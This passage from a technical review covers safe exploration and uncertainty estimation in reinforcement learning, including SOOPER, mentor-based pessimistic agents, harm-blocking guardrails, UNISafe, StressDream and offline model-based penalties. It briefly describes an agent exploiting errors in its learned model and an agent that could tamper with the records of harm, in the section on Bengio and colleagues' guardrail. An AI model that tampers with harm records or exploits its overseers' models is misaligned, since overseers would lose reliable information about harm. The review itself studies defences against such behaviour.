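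An imagined rollout ends wherever the cost test would trigger the fallback to the conservative policy. Its final reward is the lowest return that policy could earn from there under any plausible model. This trains the learned policy to avoid triggering the fallback when a better safe route exists. In an experiment on two simulated tasks, ending rollouts early lowered costs, which otherwise stayed high, and the agent used the fallback less and less during training.

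The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. A second theorem limits the total reward that the agent loses over N episodes, compared with the best safe policy, to the order of

Γ^(7/2) √N

where Γ is the most information that the agent's observations could provide about the dynamics. The average loss per episode shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), which is the case for very smooth dynamics.

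Both theorems assume that the true dynamics always lie within the plausible set and that the noise is Gaussian. They also assume that the dynamics, rewards and costs change gradually between nearby states, with known limits on how fast. The edge of a hole breaks this assumption because the damage jumps from 0 to 1 there. Both theorems also require the conservative policy to stay within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.

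The λ in the safety theorem can also be impractically large. It equals

λ = K × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √D) β / σ_noise

where K is the larger of the highest cost per step and a constant of the model, D is the number of state dimensions, and σ_noise is the standard deviation of the noise. With K = 1, γ = 0.99, D = 4, β = 2 and σ_noise = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at a single step would add almost 6 to the predicted cost, and a robot with a budget of 0.1 would practically never leave its fallback. When Wendl and colleagues tried several values of λ on a cart-pole task, higher values kept costs within the budget more reliably and lower ones earned more reward. In practice, safety depends partly on that choice.

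### From simulators to a race car

The version of SOOPER in the experiments estimates uncertainty from the disagreement in an ensemble of neural networks, so the theorems don't strictly apply to it. The experiments compared it with SAILR, which is also designed for safe exploration, and with two standard methods that don't guarantee safety during learning. On five simulated tasks, the agent started with a policy trained under somewhat different dynamics. SOOPER kept its average cost within the budget on all five throughout training, and its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the budget. In a further test, the conservative policy was learned from two million stored transitions, and SOOPER again stayed within the budget and outperformed the other methods.

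Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five repetitions, SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout training and ended up earning about twice as much reward as its starting policy. This is good evidence that the method works with imperfect models, since delays in the controls and measurements made the car hard to predict.

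The conservative fallback policy also helped the agent learn. When Wendl and colleagues replaced it with a rule that simply braked, in a navigation task with a small goal, the agent stayed safe but learned more slowly. Agents that had to learn a policy from scratch didn't succeed within 200 episodes with either fallback.

The budget limits the average cost, so a single run can still exceed it. The agent is also reset after each episode. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets and stricter limits on particular states to future work.

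### Planning for the worst and asking a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent in an environment that never resets and can depend on the entire history. The agent has a mentor instead of a fallback policy. The mentor can be a human or a program known to be safe.

The agent keeps a belief over a possibly infinite list of world models. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the best expected return under the least favourable of them. With β = 0.95 and the earlier slip rates of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3, the agent considers all three after 10 practice crossings but ignores 0.3 after 30, when the other two have a combined probability of 0.97. Choi and Li's pruning had the same effect, but Cohen and Hutter's agent repeats the selection at every step, so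 a dropped model can easily return.

To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour from its beliefs. It calculates three numbers, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- X is the return that the mentor would get if both sampled models were correct.
- Y is the agent's own worst-case return.
- Z is a random positive number, for example between 0 and 2.

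The agent compares the return the mentor might get with the return its own best plan would get in the worst case. It asks the mentor if the mentor's return is higher by more than a random margin, so it asks most often when the mentor might do much better. If the two returns are 0.8 and 0.5, for example, it asks with a probability of 15%. It always asks when every plan could lead to a return of zero.

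Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Both results assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are on the agent's lists.

The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only 0.5. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. An agent that only imitated the mentor would keep choosing tails half the time.

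### Events without precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem is that if an event E has never happened before, then with high probability the agent will never be the first to cause it, although the mentor might be. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it in advance.

The proof uses a copy of the true environment that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before E can tell the copy from the original, so the ratio c_E between their probabilities stays the same. If β is high enough, the copy remains among the models the agent considers. Any plan that would cause E at once then has a worst-case return of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The probability that this protection holds for the agent's whole life is at least

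1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w)

where w is the initial probability of the true environment. If w is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, a 95% guarantee needs β = 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could control the agent for an initial period, after which w might be much higher. Even if w rose to 0.5, β would still have to be 0.999975, and the agent would have to take very improbable models seriously.

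The theorem applies to harmless events as well as harmful ones. If nobody has ever used the short path, a sufficiently pessimistic robot leaves the first crossing to its mentor. Once the mentor has crossed, even if only by luck, crossing is no longer unprecedented. More specific events, such as crossing during a thaw, can still be unprecedented.

The agent is a mathematical ideal, because updating its belief exactly would require adding up probabilities over an infinite list of models. Cohen and Hutter give an approximate algorithm, but it also considers every possible history up to its planning horizon. With γ = 0.99 and an allowed error of 0.01, that horizon is 459 steps. Even with two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are more than 10⁴¹⁴ such histories. The agent is tractable only with very simple models.

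The theorems about performance and asking hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. Plaut and colleagues also object that such results compare the agent with a mentor starting from whatever situation the agent has reached. By this standard, a robot stuck in a hole matches its mentor, because the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem partly addresses this problem, but only for unprecedented events.

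### Later agents with mentors

Plaut and colleagues compare the agent and the mentor when both start from the same point and each then follows its own course. Their agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to propose an action, then checks how far the present situation is from the nearest one in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If the distance is above a threshold, it asks for help. Both the total reward it loses relative to the mentor and the number of times it asks for help grow more slowly than the number of steps T.

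The agent can still end up asking many questions. The proven limit on them grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, the limit for a million steps is 100,000 questions with two dimensions and about 530,000 with ten. The agent also needs a measure of distance between situations that reflects danger. If two patches of ice look alike but one is much thinner, a robot that applies the mentor's advice about the thicker patch to the thinner one could fall through.

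*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies Cohen and Hutter's design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's belief allows for rewards as low as −L. It maximises its ordinary expected return under that belief. After a long run of good rewards, it expects familiar behaviour to remain safe, but it can't rule out a reward of −L if it tries something new. Since any gain would be small by comparison, it avoids novelty without a separate search for the worst model.

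A mentor takes over whenever the best expected return, scaled as an average reward per step, is −1 or lower. Suppose L is 99 and the agent expects a reward of 1 at every step from now on, unless there is a disaster, in which case it loses 99 at every step instead. If the probability of disaster is p, the expected return is 1 − 100p, so the mentor takes over when p reaches 0.02.

Mentors also take control at random so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, over T steps, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows no faster than about T^(2/3). Cohen and Hutter proved no such rate. The new safety theorem covers events that a short computer program can recognise, and its bound, unlike the older one, doesn't get weaker in a more complex environment. The performance result still compares the agent with the mentors starting from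 the situation the agent has reached, so Plaut and colleagues' objection applies to it too.

The random handovers become rare very slowly. At step t, a new one starts with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, the mentors would still make about 70% of the decisions after a million steps, and about 4% after a trillion. A designer could reduce the mentors' share sooner, but the proof would no longer apply.

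Ebtekar and Cohen leave computable versions to future work. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, examines what happens when a learned predictor replaces the ideal one. A predictor can be accurate on average over its training data and still be badly wrong about actions that are rare in those data, which leaves room for model exploitation. For returns between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's predicted value is at most

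δ + √( (ln 2) c η / 2 )

Here η is the predictor's average error in bits over a training episode, and δ is the probability that the policy reaches a situation more than c times as common under that policy as in training. With η = 0.001, c = 10 and δ = 0.05, the error could be as large as 0.11.

An error of that size can make the agent keep control when it should ask the mentor. Suwandi derives a more conservative threshold with which the agent always asks when the ideal agent would, though it also asks some unnecessary questions. But even an agent that asks at exactly the right times may not avoid all the dangerous events that the ideal agent avoids, because prediction errors also affect what it does when it doesn't ask.

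An agent can also learn a model of how a trusted person behaves and stay close to it while pursuing reward. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), this approach is not robust if the model is an ordinary Bayesian one, because the model gives some probability to strange actions it can't rule out, and the agent can exploit them. A pessimistic model instead follows the rule "Don't do anything I might never do", and the agent can decline to act and ask for help when the model is too uncertain. The paper acknowledges that the continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

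### Blocking actions that might cause harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) separates caution from planning. Any agent can propose an action, and a guardrail blocks it if any plausible theory of the world gives the action too high a probability of harm.

The guardrail ranks the theories by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then blocks any action whose probability of harm exceeds a threshold C under any remaining theory. If α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, the true theory stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it stays, the highest estimate of harm in the set is never below the true probability of harm.

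If the three slip rates on the pond are equally likely at first, α = 0.03 is low enough for a 90% guarantee. After ten crossings, the slip rate of 0.3 still has a probability of 0.18, so the guardrail still counts it and, with C = 0.15, blocks the short path. After 30 crossings, its probability is just below 0.03, so the guardrail drops it. The highest remaining estimate is 0.1, which is below C, so the robot may take the short path. The guardrail relaxes as the robot learns, but with α = 0.2 it would have allowed that path after only ten crossings.

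Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on an "exploding bandit", a choice among ten options in which the most rewarding ones are also the most dangerous. Each option has some combination of ten possible features. A hidden list determines which features are valuable, and an option's average reward is the number of valuable features it has. The agent receives this average plus random noise, and the bandit explodes if that reward exceeds a fixed limit. Each episode lasts at most 25 choices, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

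The guardrail blocked few options when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as a simpler one that averaged the probability of harm over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show a clear advantage for using the most pessimistic plausible theory.

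There are 1,024 possible lists of valuable features, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. At values that low, the guardrail blocks almost everything. At larger values, the guardrail still overestimated harm more often than the theorem guarantees. But when α was high, it usually underestimated the danger of options with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, which are the most important ones to block.

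In the test, the agent often died when C was 0.1, even with a guardrail that had access to the true probabilities. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying. SOOPER avoids this problem, at least on average, because its budget covers the whole run.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that could tamper with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish a theory about actual harm from one about recorded harm. With a low enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories and can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering counts as harmful under the theory about actual harm. Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to estimate the probabilities with a neural network without letting the agent exploit the network's errors. To limit excessive caution, they suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour,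 as in Cohen and Hutter's design.

### What each agent has to trust

SOOPER falls back on its conservative policy whenever the test fails. Suppose a thaw opens a hole on the long path after that policy has been trained. The predicted cost of the long path may rise above the budget, but SOOPER still uses the policy, so the robot walks towards the hole. A human guide could see the hole and choose another route. But no human could advise a race car 60 times per second, and a guide who doesn't notice the hole gives no better protection than the old policy.

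The designs also require different information about harm. SOOPER needs a measure of cost, which it can learn from experience, and Bengio and colleagues' guardrail needs data about which outcomes are harmful. Cohen and Hutter's agent and its successor need neither if their mentors avoid the harm. This helps when nobody can list the dangers in advance, but the agent inherits any dangerous habits its mentor has.

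Cohen and Hutter, Ebtekar and Cohen, and Bengio and colleagues all assume that the true model has nonzero prior probability. If that assumption fails, each design can settle on a wrong model, as Choi and Li's planner can. A guardrail with C = 0.12 that had settled on a slip rate of 0.1 would allow the short path even if the true rate were 0.15. A mentor wouldn't correct this error unless the agent asked, and an agent that is confident in a wrong model has little reason to ask.

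Bengio and colleagues' guardrail can block actions, but it doesn't supply a safe alternative. In the bandit experiment, the episode ended when the guardrail had blocked every option. In other settings, stopping can be more dangerous than continuing, as it may be for a robot halfway across melting ice.

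## Calibrated thresholds in image-based world models

A camera does not directly give a robot positions and speeds to plan with. A 128-by-128-pixel colour image contains 49,152 numbers, most of them irrelevant to where the robot is heading. Many world models therefore learn to compress each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and to predict how that state changes after each action.

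*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a safety system built on a model of this kind, DreamerV3. A neural network or a human operator proposes each action, and UNISafe either lets it through or replaces it with a safer one. Like ADA-MCTS, UNISafe compares ensemble disagreement with a threshold, but derives the threshold from data.

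Latent models can predict safe outcomes for unsafe actions. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a simulated car drives into a forbidden zone that it never entered during training. The model has no data on what happens there, so it predicts that the car jumps to a safe place. Checking only whether the predicted state looks familiar would miss this error, so UNISafe measures uncertainty about the transition, given both the current latent state and the action.

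### Disagreement between latent predictions

Seo and colleagues train an ensemble of five or ten small networks alongside the world model. Each network predicts the next latent state as a bell curve with its own mean and variance. The epistemic uncertainty u is the Jensen–Rényi divergence of the K predictions:

u = H( average of the K distributions ) − average of the K values of H, with H(p) = −ln ∫ p(z)² dz

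H is a form of entropy with an exact formula for mixtures of bell curves, so the robot doesn't need to estimate it by sampling. The first term measures the total uncertainty, and subtracting the second removes the noise that the networks predict.

Suppose two networks predict how far the robot will slide on the pond, and their means are 4 cm apart. If both predict the same variance σ², the formula reduces to

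u = −ln[ (1 + e^(−d²/4σ²)) / 2 ]

where d is the distance between the means. With a standard deviation of 1 cm, u is 0.67, close to the maximum for two networks of ln 2, or 0.69. With a standard deviation of 4 cm, u is only 0.12, because the two curves largely overlap. The variance of the means, which ADA-MCTS uses, would be the same in both cases.

### From held-out runs to a threshold

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can set a threshold using data kept out of training. UNISafe applies it in two steps:

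1. For each held-out run, it calculates u at every step and finds the value that at most a fraction α_trans of the steps exceed. This is the run's score.
2. It sorts the N scores and takes the one in position ⌈(1 − α_cal)(N + 1)⌉, counting from the smallest, as the threshold ε. The brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose the robot has twenty held-out runs on the pond, with these scores:

0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16, 0.17, 0.18, 0.19, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23, 0.24, 0.25, 0.27, 0.28, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.42, 0.48

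With α_cal = 0.1, the position is 0.9 × 21 = 18.9, rounded up to 19, so the threshold is the 19th score, 0.42. If the next run is like the others, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 21 gaps before, between and after these twenty scores. Two of the gaps lie above 0.42, so the chance of exceeding the threshold is 2/21, or about 9.5%.

This argument assumes that the twenty scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Steps within a run aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before, so Seo and colleagues calculate one score per run. With α_trans also at 0.1, the method guarantees at least a 90% probability that at least 90% of the steps in a new run will score at or below 0.42. A run of 100 steps could meet this standard and still set off ten false alarms.

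A lower error rate requires more runs. With α_cal = 0.05, the threshold is the highest of the twenty scores, 0.48. With α_cal = 0.04, the threshold would be the 21st score, which doesn't exist. Seo and colleagues used 500 runs for a simulated car and 100 for a simulated robot arm, both with an error rate of 5%. For a real arm, they had only 30 runs and used an error rate of 10%.

The guarantee also holds only on average across the calibration sets the robot might have collected. With a single set of 30 runs, there is about a 15% chance that fewer than 85% of new runs will meet the standard.

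Exchangeability is hard to maintain in use. The held-out runs come from the same source as the training data, but a robot under the filter's control, or one with a new operator, may behave differently. UNISafe also sets the threshold on states encoded from real images but applies it to imagined states. The stated error rate therefore holds for runs like the held-out ones, but may not hold when the robot needs protection.

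The held-out data contain no unfamiliar transitions, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not the number of dangerous transitions the threshold misses.

### Acting before the robot reaches the threshold

An alarm at the edge of a patch of unknown ice is little help to a robot that is already sliding towards it. UNISafe uses reachability analysis, a method from control theory, to work out which states lead to trouble whatever the robot does. It first gives each state a margin:

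margin(z, u) = min( ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) )

Here ℓ(z) comes from a classifier trained on labelled failures and is negative when the robot has failed, and κ is a positive constant. The margin is therefore negative if the state is a known failure or if the uncertainty is above the threshold. The value of a state is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can:

V(now) = min( margin now, maxₐ V(next) )

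Suppose the robot is gliding towards an unfamiliar patch, with ε = 0.42, κ = 1 and no known failures nearby. If it brakes now, its uncertainty will peak at 0.32, so braking has a value of 0.10. If it takes another stride, it can no longer stop before the patch, where the uncertainty is 0.62. The stride therefore has a value of −0.20, even if its own transition has an uncertainty of only 0.2.

Calculating V exactly is impractical for latent states with hundreds of dimensions, so UNISafe learns an approximation from imagined rollouts of up to 20 or 30 steps. It allows a proposed action if the value of the next state is above a small margin δ. Otherwise, a fallback policy chooses the action with the highest value. Seo and colleagues also describe a version that halts and asks for human help if even the fallback action's uncertainty is above ε. In a demonstration, the system kept working when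 the colour of a block changed slightly and halted when the images differed greatly from the training data.

### Results with cars, blocks and a Jenga tower

Seo and colleagues first trained a model for the simulated car on 1,000 safe runs, with no examples of failure. With the calibrated threshold, UNISafe correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced accuracy on unsafe states to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced accuracy on safe states to 85%. The calibrated threshold balanced the two well here, although conformal prediction provides no guarantee about unsafe states.

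In a second test, the car had to avoid an obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 expert runs that kept clear of danger and a varying number of random runs that sometimes failed. LatentSafe is the same kind of filter without the uncertainty term. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Random runs | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
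|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The uncertainty term helps most when failures are missing from the data and makes no difference once there are plenty of them. UNISafe's model doesn't learn while the robot is working, but retraining it on broader data would reduce the area it avoids.

The car test also exposed a weakness in treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous. The area outside the map was safe but absent from the data. To stop UNISafe from avoiding this area, Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. A robot with only a camera would not have that information.

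The next task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three with a simulated arm. Each filter supervised the same task policy from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with the variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

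UNISafe halved the failure rate but replaced more than a third of the actions. The version that used only the variance of the means failed slightly less often but left many more runs unfinished, which supports choosing a measure that allows for noise.

A limit on uncertainty also worked better than a penalty. Seo and colleagues trained another policy to maximise its reward minus half of u. It failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% on a harder version with blocks of varying size, weight and friction. With UNISafe supervising it, the failure rates were 26% and 36%. They report only one penalty weight, so a heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap.

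In the hardware test, a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower. The training data were 720 runs, 90 of which ended in failure. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. It collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with LatentSafe. This is strong evidence that the uncertainty term prevents accidents on a real robot with imperfect data. However, every replayed sequence had caused a collapse, so the test doesn't measure how often the filter interferes with good moves. The blocks were also arranged essentially as they were in training.

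### Looking for bad outcomes with StressDream

UNISafe averages over the randomness in its model's predictions, which Seo and colleagues list as a limitation. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation for video world models, which generate footage of an imagined future. Many of these are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a video in small steps. Once the past images and the robot's actions are fixed, the starting noise determines the video. Random noise gives a nominal sample, and a rare accident may not appear even in many such samples. For example, if a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans from a height, the first few videos may show no spill.

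StressDream searches for noise that leads to a bad outcome, and prefers actions for which even that outcome is acceptable:

best action = argminₐ max over noise of C( video(noise, a) )

A person describes the bad outcome in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". A vision-language model judges whether the video matches the description, and C rises with the model's confidence that it does. StressDream changes the noise in 10 or 20 steps to raise C.

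This search can easily produce noise unlike what the video model was trained on, and the resulting videos are implausible. StressDream therefore penalizes atypical noise. In the model for robot arms, the noise consists of 57,600 numbers, so its length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is almost always within about 2 of √57,600 = 240. The penalty keeps the length close to this value and discourages correlations and repeating patterns.

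In a test with a simulated car whose steering randomly reversed 20% of the time, StressDream detected most of the possible failures with few false alarms. Without the penalty, it generated many failures that could not happen. On real robot tasks, guiding the videos this way increased the share of failures detected from 54% to 94%.

Seo and colleagues also used it to improve a robot policy. They took 40 successful demonstrations of each of six tasks and looked for ways the same actions could have failed. If they found one, they gave that demonstration a tenth of the normal weight in training. The policy succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 39% when all demonstrations counted equally, presumably because it copied less from demonstrations that had succeeded by luck.

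Even with the penalty for atypical noise, StressDream doesn't measure how likely an accident is, a weakness it shares with tree searches that take the minimum over outcomes. In the car test, a failure counted as possible if any sequence of steering reversals could cause it. StressDream also takes several minutes to generate each video, so it is better suited to testing and training policies than to live control.

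An adverse sample is also limited to what the model can generate. When the researchers tried to produce a crash with a driving model that had no crashes in its training data, the other car vanished from the scene. More searching would not have corrected this, because the error came from missing data. StressDream needs a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty to detect such gaps.

### Imagined runs that drift back to the familiar

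*Biased Dreams* casts doubt on whether ensemble disagreement can provide that warning. Its experiments used the recurrent state-space model, the type of latent model used in the Dreamer family, on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a cheetah run, making a one-legged robot hop, and making a two-legged robot run. Each task had five training runs of a million steps each. The experiments tested two versions of the model, one with continuous latent states and one with categorical ones. As in UNISafe, a separate ensemble of five networks predicted the next latent state.

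The main test started from the ten states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest in each training run. From each state, the model produced ten rollouts of 50 steps using only its own predictions, and ten in which a new observation corrected the latent state at every step. A decoder translated the latent states into body positions. The researchers then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the positions.

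In the purely imagined rollouts, the error grew with time from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but disagreement didn't. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states, and soon fell to the same level in those from unfamiliar states, where it began high. The rollouts with regular corrections stayed accurate from familiar states and became more accurate from unfamiliar ones.

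The proposed explanation is an attractor, a region of latent states towards which the predictions drift. On the pond, the model might predict that the robot steps onto new ice and, a few steps later, is gliding across familiar ice. All five networks have good data on familiar ice, so their predictions agree, even though the real robot is still on the new ice. *Biased Dreams* contrasts this with an ensemble that predicts physical positions directly. When that ensemble started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, which revealed the problem.

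The drift also made purely imagined rollouts consistently predict more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, while the corrected rollouts predicted reward accurately. A trained agent spends much of its time in rewarding states, so the familiar regions are probably rewarding too.

The evidence for the attractor itself comes from two-dimensional maps of a few rollouts, and *Biased Dreams* presents it as an observation that still needs a formal explanation. Part of the fall in disagreement may also be a selection effect, because states picked for unusually high disagreement tend to be followed by states with less, even without an attractor. But this can't explain the results from familiar states, where the error grew and disagreement never rose.

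*Biased Dreams* suggests that the problem comes from how these models learn their latent states, so a better uncertainty estimate alone would not solve it. It proposes restructuring the latent space, using a more principled inference method in training, or representing latent states differently, but it doesn't test any of these remedies.

UNISafe is partly protected against the drift. Its value function keeps the lowest margin in a rollout, so an early step that crosses the threshold still counts if disagreement falls afterwards. Each check during operation also starts from a new image. The greater danger is a rollout that starts in familiar states and gradually becomes inaccurate without any step crossing the threshold. UNISafe learns its value function from such rollouts, so it could overestimate safety just as the models in *Biased Dreams* overestimated reward.

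### A calibrated threshold on a biased score

New images don't always correct the problem. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied a different type of latent model, with a fixed, pre-trained image encoder, that predicted how a T-shaped block would move as a simulated robot pushed it. Partway through some runs, they made the floor slippery. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A disagreement threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate flagged only 2% of the slippery runs. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

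Each prediction in this test was made only one step ahead from three real images, so drift over a rollout can't explain the result. Khan and Šiljak found that the networks relied on the pusher's speed, which was one of their inputs, and did not use the block's response, so they all made the same mistake. The ensemble had only three members, trained much less than the original model, but the original model did not use the block's response either.

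Suppose a thaw has the same effect on the pond and multiplies every score by 0.77. The highest of the twenty scores falls from 0.48 to 0.37, so none reaches the threshold of 0.42, even though the prediction errors almost triple. The threshold was calculated correctly, but its guarantee doesn't cover the thaw, because runs on melting ice are not exchangeable with runs on firm ice.

The conformal guarantee holds even for a useless score. If the robot drew a random number for each run and calibrated a threshold on those numbers, it would flag at most about 10% of familiar runs and about the same share of dangerous ones. Conformal prediction controls how often the robot is cautious unnecessarily. For the robot to be cautious when it should be, the score must rise with the error, which has to be tested separately, for instance by making the floor slippery. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy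 for a biased score because most of the extra alarms would come from harmless runs.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, propose a different score. Their model, LucidWM, learns an amount of evidence S for each combination of latent state and action, and training pushes S down wherever experience doesn't support it. The doubt about a transition is

doubt = W/(W + S)

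where W is a constant. With W = 2, the doubt is 0.01 when S is 198 and 0.1 when S is 18. LucidWM converts each doubt into a degree of trust and multiplies these together along the rollout. After ten steps with a doubt of 0.1, the remaining trust is about 0.39. Because the trust can't rise again, a rollout that drifts back to familiar states doesn't regain it.

LucidWM raised an alarm before each of the 20 falls that Wen and colleagues examined, whereas the entropy of the model's predictions signaled none of them. In a navigation test, an agent that acted on the trust score S reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. These results are promising, but they come from small case studies, and S is itself the output of a neural network. S could remain high if the latent state omits what has changed, as it might when the floor becomes slippery.

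A robot can also compare each prediction with the image that follows. On the slippery floor, this observed error rose to 2.08 times its usual level, and Khan and Šiljak recommend basing trust on quantities the robot can measure this way. Conformal prediction can calibrate a threshold for the observed error, as it does for disagreement. But the robot has to take a step before it can measure the error. On a long crossing, a robot that slid unexpectedly near the bank would have time to turn back, but beside the hole it might already be falling when it first measured a large error.

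## From cautious training on fixed data to live interaction

A robot can compare a prediction with the next camera image only while it is operating. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains entirely on recorded data, so it can't test its model's predictions about actions missing from that data.

Suppose the records from the pond contain only crossings by the long path, which is worth 6. The model also predicts values for three untried routes. Each is worth 3, but the model predicts 1, 4 and 9, so training favours the third. A robot learning on the ice would try that route, get about 3 and correct its model, but a robot learning from records never gets that correction. Longer training only gives it more time to find routes that the model overrates.

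### Subtracting uncertainty from reward

The usual remedy is to train the agent on a reduced reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u measures the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u is 2 for the overrated route, λ = 1 lowers its value to 7, and the robot still takes it. With λ = 2 the value is 5, so the robot takes the long path. But with λ = 5, the robot would also reject an untried route that the model correctly predicts is worth 8, with an uncertainty of 0.5.

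The approach goes back to two methods from 2020. *MOPO* subtracts the penalty at every imagined step. It proves that the resulting policy can do as well as any policy that keeps to states where the model's uncertainty is small. With a perfect model and u = 0 everywhere, that includes the best policy. *MOReL* divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. An unknown pair earns a large fixed penalty and sends the imagined agent to HALT, a state it can never leave. Both methods would become less cautious with more data, but an offline dataset doesn't grow.

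The choice of u matters as much as the choice of λ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes MOPO's measure as ensemble disagreement. However, *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that the original experiments used only the largest noise estimate of any ensemble member. In the first ensemble example, the largest predicted standard deviation is 2 cm for the new patch of ice and 3.3 cm for the familiar, erratic one. With λ = 1 and an expected reward of 7 on each patch, MOPO's measure gives scores of 5 and 3.7, so the robot prefers the new patch. Using the standard deviation of the members' means instead gives 4 and 6.3, so the robot prefers the familiar one.

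### Walking robots trained on records

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied the penalty to two physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Its model, RWM-U, predicts the robot's next measurements from the last 32 steps. The model has five output networks on top of a shared memory, and u is the variance of their means. In a test on ANYmal D data, this variance rose with the prediction error as the model ran forward on its own predictions. The policy trains on imagined runs of 100 steps.

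With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in imagination, but in the real dynamics they collided with things or failed to walk. At 2 or above, the robots stood still or made only small movements. A value of 1 worked well. Imagined reward is not a reliable way to choose λ, because it is highest when the policy is exploiting the model. Someone has to test the policies outside the model, which takes some of the live interaction that offline training is supposed to avoid.

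Li and colleagues also varied the mixture of simulated and real data, with a million recorded steps in total. These are the normalised scores on the real ANYmal D:

| Training data or policy | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 simulated steps | 0.82 |
| 800,000 simulated, 200,000 real | 0.91 |
| 600,000 simulated, 400,000 real | 0.78 |
| 400,000 simulated, 600,000 real | 0.59 |
| The policy that collected the data | 0.79 |
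| A policy trained by live interaction with a simulator | 0.88 |

Some real data helped, but results were much worse when most of the data was real. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of falls and other risky events in the real records. If they are right, collecting data cautiously makes the next model worse, because the data contains no falls for the model to learn from.

The penalty in RWM-U stays the same after deployment. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvári, 2025) explains why that may be a mistake, using bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. No single λ suits both short and long deployments. An agent that starts with recorded data and has only a few choices to make does well by picking the option with the highest lower confidence bound, which favours options the data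 cover. Over a long deployment, picking the option with the highest upper confidence bound works better, although it makes the agent explore too much at first.

### Why HiP3 keeps both bold and cautious policies

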